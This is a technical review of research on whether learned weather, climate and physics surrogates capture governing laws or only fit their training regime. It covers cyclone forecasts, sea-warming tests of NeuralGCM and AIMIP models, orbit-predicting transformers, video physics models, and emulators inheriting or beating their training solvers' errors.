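Learned models now predict a cyclone's path better than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared them with ECMWF's ensemble on storms from 2025. FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than the ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both models also located the strongest winds more accurately, but they underestimated the peak winds at short and intermediate lead times.

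The training data include storms of hurricane strength, so the models' weak winds aren't necessarily a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that the models' winds stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on the operational analyses.

Synthetic storms could provide training examples that the historical record lacks. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona (2022) in a differentiable weather model until it produced a storm with a path like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other uses. A surrogate trained on them would also learn any errors in the weather model.

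### Raising the temperature of the sea

Researchers often test a climate model on a warmer planet by raising the sea-surface temperature everywhere by the same amount and running the model for years. They have no observations to compare the results with, so they use physics-based climate models as the reference. Those models have errors too, but they agree on some responses, such as land warming more than the sea.

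*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), the paper that introduced NeuralGCM, reports eight 34-year runs at each of three levels of warming: +1 K, +2 K and +4 K. Six runs remained stable at +1 K, six at +2 K and four at +4 K. The model's response to warming was broadly similar to that of a physics-based model at +1 K and +2 K, but very different at +4 K.

In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a later version of the model and several runs at each level. They held the global average surface pressure fixed to keep the model stable. The table gives global averages per degree of sea-surface warming, from 36-year runs.

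| | Physics-based models, +4 K | NeuralGCM, +2 K | NeuralGCM, +4 K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warming of the air near the surface | 1.05 K | 0.97 K | 0.75 K |
| Increase in precipitation | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

Based on the per-degree rates, the air in NeuralGCM warms by 1.9 K when the sea warms by 2 K, but by only 3.0 K when the sea warms by 4 K. Chen and colleagues expected the model to warm too little because it lacks feedbacks from the land. The weaker response at +4 K may also arise because a learned component is operating outside its training range. In one-year runs, however, the response fell less, from 0.94 K per degree at +2 K to 0.89 K at +4 K.

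NeuralGCM makes larger errors that do not show up in global averages. The southern jet stream moves towards the pole by 0.38° of latitude per degree of warming in the physics-based models, but towards the equator by 0.64° in NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM also cools the air around the base of the tropical stratosphere far too much.

Chen and colleagues trace that cooling to the training data. In recent decades the sea has warmed while the lower stratosphere has cooled, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss. NeuralGCM takes sea-surface temperature as an input, but not the concentration of either gas, so it probably learned to associate a warmer sea with a colder stratosphere. This association doesn't cause errors when the two change together, as they did in the historical record, but the experiment changes only the sea-surface temperature.

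Adding carbon dioxide as an input creates a different problem. Its concentration has risen steadily, so a network can infer the date from it and learn when individual events, such as major El Niños, occurred. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, therefore excluded carbon dioxide as an input in their comparison of eight learned and hybrid climate models. The modellers trained their models on ERA5 up to 2014, with a small exception for DLESyM, and then simulated 1979 to 2024 using historical sea-surface temperatures.

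Most of the eight matched ERA5's average climate better than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model, though GFDL-CM4 had no training on ERA5. They also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño well. Three of them, including ACE2.1, a version of the learned emulator ACE2, missed much of the extra warming in 2015–2024. The differences were much larger when the modellers raised the sea-surface temperature by 2 K and 4 K:

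| Model | Type | Response over land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GFDL-CM4 (+4 K only) | physics-based | warms more than the sea |
| NeuralGCM-HRD | hybrid | warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | learned | warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | learned | warms, but without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 | learned | cools |

Cooling over land is implausible, and those three models also warmed the air over the sea too little. An earlier version of ACE2 that received carbon dioxide as an input reproduced the historical warming trend, so Henn and colleagues think removing that input probably explains why ACE2.1 did not. Reproducing the trend doesn't show whether the earlier version had learned the effect of carbon dioxide or only its correlation with temperature.

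DLESyM's result suggests that a model can respond plausibly without a built-in solver. But DLESyM fills the gaps in the sea-surface map by interpolating across the continents, and the experiment raised those values too, so the network received warmer inputs over land, which may have helped. Differences in how the models fill these gaps don't explain all the results, since NeuralGCM and ACE2.1 handle them similarly and respond very differently.

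The historical record also contains few patterns of sea-surface temperature. *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025) tested ACE2 on other patterns by changing the temperature in one patch of ocean at a time. The researchers trained ACE2 on simulations from a physics-based model, so they could check its response to each patch against that model's. ACE2's results reconstructed the historical changes in the planet's energy balance reasonably well, but its responses to some patches were significantly wrong, especially in the subtropical northeast Pacific. The paper suggests that the training patterns may have been too similar to one another. The linear model of the Poisson equation also failed because its training examples were too similar.

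### Inputs that change little with the climate

Another approach is to choose variables whose values stay in a similar range as the planet warms. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler et al., 2021) applies this to a climate model's learned closures for clouds, turbulence and radiation. A closure trained on the raw variables in a cold climate fails clearly in a warm one.

Humidity shows why. At 25 °C and a relative humidity of 80%, air near the sea surface contains about 16 grams of water vapour per kilogram. At 29 °C and the same relative humidity, it contains about 20 grams, as much as the air at 25 °C could hold if it were saturated. A network that receives the specific humidity q, the mass of vapour per kilogram of air, has to extrapolate. One can instead give it approximately the relative humidity,

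q / q_sat(T, p)

where q_sat is the value of q at which air of temperature T and pressure p is saturated. This ratio is 0.8 in both cases.

Temperature needs a different change of variables, because every level of the atmosphere warms. Convection depends on whether air rising from near the surface would be warmer, and so lighter, than the air around it. One can therefore replace the temperature at each level with the buoyancy a rising plume would have there, which changes less between climates. Beucler and colleagues also transform the outputs, so that the relation between inputs and outputs that the network has to learn stays nearly the same across climates.

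Rescaling works only if the inputs include every variable that affects the output, as with the Reynolds number in the pipe example. It would not stop NeuralGCM from simulating a cooler stratosphere when only the sea warms, because the model would still lack the real causes of stratospheric cooling as inputs.

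## Tests of whether a model has learned the governing law

Accuracy on held-out cases can't show that a model has learned the governing law, because different rules can give the same predictions for every case of the kind tested. Planetary orbits are the standard example. In Newton's theory, a planet at position r, measured from the sun, has the acceleration

d²r/dt² = −GM r/|r|³

where M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Kepler's older description has no forces. The planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. For a single light planet the two descriptions give the same orbit, so no number of held-out orbits can tell them apart. They differ only on other problems, such as the force on the planet or the effect of a second large planet.

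For a linear equation, researchers can sometimes read the law from the trained weights, as Queiruga and colleagues did with the Green's function. Most surrogates require more indirect tests.

### Fine-tuning on forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and predicted the next position. On new systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planets don't move. At 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

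They then used a test called an inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from limited data in one way rather than another. The probe works like this:

1. Make 100 small data sets. Each pairs 100 orbit sequences with the values of a simple function of the true Newtonian state, which consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each data set.
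3. Collect all the copies' predictions for the same new sequences.
4. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

If the transformer extrapolates from the Newtonian state, its copies should give similar predictions for sequences with similar states, as the oracle does. But the copies often gave different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different states.

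In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the force vectors along the orbits of the solar system's eight planets, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². On five samples of predictions, the search returned five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance r. The same search found the correct law in all five samples of the oracle's predictions.

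The transformer's predictions didn't follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but this goes too far. The five samples were random draws from one test set, and a search will return a different bad formula each time if the predictions are far from any simple formula.

The planets' masses also complicate the test. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so it can't be inferred from the orbit alone, yet the force is proportional to it. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion. The search then returned m₁e^(−r), which falls with distance but is still wrong. Mass can't explain the poor force vectors either, because the researchers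 scaled the vectors so that the largest in each orbit had length 1.

Results from the board game Othello suggest that such models instead keep the information needed for prediction and lose some of the rest. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model of Othello moves to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the same legal next moves as the true one. Similarly, a model can predict orbits without representing a force.

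### Readouts from a frozen model

Fine-tuning changes the model under test, so a bad result could come from the fine-tuning. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained weights. They took the activations h from one of the transformer's later blocks and fitted only a linear readout, Wh + b, to the force. The table gives results on 50 test sets from outside the training distribution.

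| Method | What training changes | Correlation with the true force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear readout from the raw inputs | the readout | 0.45 |
| Linear readout from the frozen transformer | the readout | 0.91 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | the last layer | 0.65 |
| Full fine-tuning | all the weights | 0.05 |

Full fine-tuning changed the later blocks most. The neurons that changed most in those blocks became less correlated with the planet's speed and distance, but their correlation with mass didn't fall. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of our sun. That plausibly explains the poor force vectors in the solar system, but it doesn't explain the strange formulas, because those came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with star masses from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's.

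A successful readout shows that the activations contain enough information to calculate the force approximately, but not that the transformer uses the force to predict the next position. Altering the activations along the readout's direction and seeing whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly would test this. Applying the same readout to an untrained transformer would show how much of the correlation comes from training. The recovered law was also only approximate. Its formula contained 1/r² plus a leftover term, and the readout's average error was about 25%.

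Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues tested models that had not learned to predict the next state of a supernova explosion well. A linear readout of the gas's internal energy had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true value. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, because the models learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning.

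The probe's scores depend on both what the model learned and how fine-tuning changes it. They are still useful to someone who plans to fine-tune the model. In the Othello tests, models with better probe scores also did better when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them on new questions about the board.

### Orbit models with other inductive biases

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the transformer's design. Each coordinate is rounded to one of 7,000 values, and the transformer treats each value as a separate symbol. Before training, the symbols for neighbouring positions are unrelated. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear map from symbols to coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and it is hard to calculate 1/r² from such a crude map.

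Liu and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on continuous positions, with noise added to the inputs so that the models learned to cope with their own errors. These models predicted orbits more accurately than models with rounded positions. What they represented internally depended on how many past positions they received:

| Past positions | R² of a linear readout of the force | R² of a linear readout of the ellipse's shape |
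| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, a model can fit an ellipse and continue along it. With two positions, it has to do something closer to Newton's calculation. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a

where a is the acceleration. The first two terms continue in a straight line, so an accurate model has to calculate the third, which is proportional to the force.

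The models with longer histories predicted orbits better, so choosing a model by its prediction error would favour Kepler's description. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would do better on unfamiliar cases, but their set-up suggests a limit for stars of other masses, because every training orbit had GM = 1. The Newtonian model uses two positions, which give the planet's location and velocity but not the strength of the star's pull. Around a star twice as heavy, it would therefore apply the wrong force, much as Shi's emulators applied the viscosity they were trained on. A model with a longer history could in principle infer the star's mass.

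Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the rounded positions and full fine-tuning but changed the original training. Their best model on this test predicted each planet's movement relative to its star. It was also trained to predict how its internal representation of each planet would change from one step to the next. They fine-tuned with 25 known forces per orbit, then measured the cosine between the predicted and true force directions. Averaged over eight planets and two time intervals, the cosine was 0.544 for this model and 0.337 for an ordinary transformer.

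Both models had the same fine-tuning budget, so the original training must affect the result. But each model was trained only once, and 0.544 is a poor score. The force always points from the planet to the star, and the model receives both positions. Doubling the star's mass doesn't change that direction, yet the score fell to 0.413 when Christou and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on orbits around heavier stars. A different model, which used the distances and relative motion between bodies, forecast ordinary orbits best.

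### Balls in simulated videos

Video models allow a more direct test, because we can see whether objects in a generated video move correctly. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simple two-dimensional simulations of balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell along parabolas. The models had to generate the rest of each video from its first few frames. The models were nearly perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range but failed outside it, and larger models and data sets didn't fix this. More varied training did help with new combinations of familiar objects.

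In one experiment, the training videos contained slow balls and fast balls but none in between. When the first frames showed a ball at a medium speed, the generated ball tended to drift towards one of the speeds seen in training. This was interpolation by the convex-hull definition, and it involved a simple law, that the ball keeps its speed. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitated the most similar training example. Colour mattered most to similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. For example, a model trained on red balls and blue squares would turn a blue ball into a blue square.

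*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) presents a theory of when training recovers the variables that generated the data. Fitting the data well doesn't guarantee this. If two hidden variables are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, rotating them by any angle gives two new variables with the same distribution, so the data can't determine which pair is the true one. Training has to favour one solution for some reason other than fit, and Zhang and colleagues assume that it favours simple functions.

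To measure simplicity, they write all inputs as strings of +1s and −1s. Every function is then a weighted sum of products of inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the longest product. Suppose a model observes x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the true variables are

z₁ = x₁x₂x₃,  z₂ = x₂,  z₃ = x₃

If the task is to predict a weighted sum of all three z's, calculating it directly from the x's has degree 3. Calculating the z's first has a total degree of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and adding them up brings it to 6, so the direct route is simpler. But for ten different weighted sums, the direct route has a total degree of 30, while the route through the z's has only 15, because the model calculates the z's only once.

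Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Training on a single task never favours recovering the true variables, but training on enough suitable tasks does. By this account, a surrogate trained to predict only the drag on a car is less likely to represent the flow correctly than one trained to predict many quantities that depend on the flow. The theory assumes that training finds the solution of lowest degree, and the result also depends on the network's design. Zhang and colleagues report that designs based on their analysis did better than standard ReLU networks and transformers at extrapolating polynomials and on a physical-law task from Kang and colleagues.

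### The equation or the solver

Most surrogates learn from a numerical solver, which only approximates the governing equation. A surrogate could therefore match its data perfectly and still have learned the solver's errors. The simplest solvers for Burgers' equation estimate the slope of the velocity u from two neighbouring grid points. A Taylor expansion gives the error:

(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)/Δx ≈ ∂u/∂x − (Δx/2) ∂²u/∂x²

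Burgers' equation multiplies the slope by u, so the error acts like an extra viscosity of uΔx/2. With a grid spacing of 0.01 and a true viscosity of 0.01, a flow at speed 2 behaves as if its viscosity were 0.02. At speed 10, the apparent viscosity is 0.06.

Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, studied how this affects hybrid models. They generated data for Burgers' equation with the two-point formula, then trained two models in which a network supplied the viscous term and a conventional formula computed the rest. One model used the same two-point formula as the data, and the other used a much more accurate, sixth-order formula. Both learned from one simulation with a maximum starting speed of 2, and the tests used speeds from 3 to 15.

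The model with the more accurate formula did much worse, producing false oscillations even on the training case and breaking down completely at a starting speed of 13. The matched model stayed stable, although it put the steep front in the wrong place and its error grew with speed. Mohan and colleagues found the same pattern for an equation that describes ocean waves. They conclude that such models absorb the solver's error, and that a hybrid may extrapolate well only because its numerical errors happen to match those in the data.

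The solver's extra viscosity could explain this. In the matched model, the known part already supplies that extra viscosity at every speed, so the network only has to learn the true viscosity. In the other model, the network has to supply both, and it has no data on how the extra viscosity grows with speed.

The experiment doesn't fully establish this explanation. Sixth-order formulas do little to damp oscillations near a steep front, so the network in that model also had a harder task. Comparing the learned term with the true viscous term and the solver's apparent viscous term would show what the network had learned. The "true" answers also came from the two-point solver, which favours the matched model, but errors in those answers can't explain why a model breaks down.

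Mohan and colleagues also propose a warning sign that works without the true answer. They calculated the largest eigenvalue of the model's Jacobian matrix, which measures how much one step of the model enlarges a small error in the current state. A value above 1 means some errors grow. For the unmatched model, it rose above 1 partway through the training case, before any test at a new speed.

Koehler and Thuerey describe the opposite effect, which they call emulator superiority. They trained emulators only on data from a coarse solver, then compared both with a much more accurate reference. Their measure is

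ξ = (emulator's error) / (training solver's error)

A value below 1 means the emulator is more accurate than the solver that produced its training data. This has been proved possible for three linear equations, including diffusion.

A calculation based on their diffusion proof shows why. For a wave with n grid points per wavelength and one choice of time step, a standard implicit solver multiplies the wave's height by 1/(1 + q/2) at each step, where q = 1 − cos(2π/n). The emulator multiplies it by 1 − cq, where c is the only trainable parameter. Training on a wave with eight points per wavelength gives c = 0.436. The table shows the fraction of the wave's height that remains after one step.

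| Grid points per wavelength | Exact | Training solver | Emulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.967 |
| 8 (training wave) | 0.857 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.667 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.500 | 0.128 |

The emulator reproduces the solver's error exactly on the training wave. On shorter waves it is far more accurate than the solver, because the form 1 − cq happens to suit them better. On the longer wave, its error is four times the solver's.

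The emulator's coefficient has therefore absorbed the solver's error, since the usual value for this formula would be c = 0.5. The same emulator still beats the solver on short waves, and the wrong coefficient helps it there. With c = 0.5, the formula would give 0.5 and 0 for the two shortest waves, which are further from the exact values. Beating the solver is thus not evidence that the emulator has found the true equation, because the inherited error and the error of the emulator's own formula can partly cancel, as in the matched models that Mohan and colleagues describe.

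Larger networks also outperformed the solver that generated their training data. Koehler and Thuerey trained a U-Net on the first two snapshots of Burgers simulations from a solver that stopped its calculations too early. The solver makes only small errors while the flow is smooth, but it later moves steep fronts at the wrong speed. The U-Net, trained only on the smooth part, moved the fronts more accurately than the solver for a number of steps. In Mohan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the numerical error was present throughout the training simulation.

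Whether a network beat its training solver also depended on the network's design. On the advection equation, nearly all the designs eventually did so on waves like those in training. When Koehler and Thuerey tested them on a wider mix of waves, only a convolutional network, which works from neighbouring points, still beat the solver. They note that the advantage shrinks as the training solver improves, and warn that scoring an emulator against its own training solver can penalise it for being more accurate.

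### What each test would show

The table compares a model that has learned the governing law with one that only fits its training regime. The first model either receives the physical parameters as inputs or can infer them from the observed motion.

| Test | Model with the law | Good fit to one regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out cases from the same range | accurate | accurate |
| Fine-tuning on a few forces | one correct force law for all samples, unless fine-tuning damages the model | poor forces, or good ones that the fine-tuning itself taught |
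| Linear readout of the force | accurate for new stars, if the model represents the force in a linear form | may be accurate on familiar orbits, but less so for new stars |
| Medium speeds missing from the training videos | the ball keeps its speed | the ball may drift towards a training speed |
| A more accurate reference solver | errors shrink as the reference improves | errors may be smallest against the training solver |

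A model can pass one test and fail another. The two-position orbit model passes the force readout almost perfectly, but it can't adjust to a star of a different mass. It has the right form of Newton's law with the training value of GM built in, so the problem shows up only when a test changes the star's mass.
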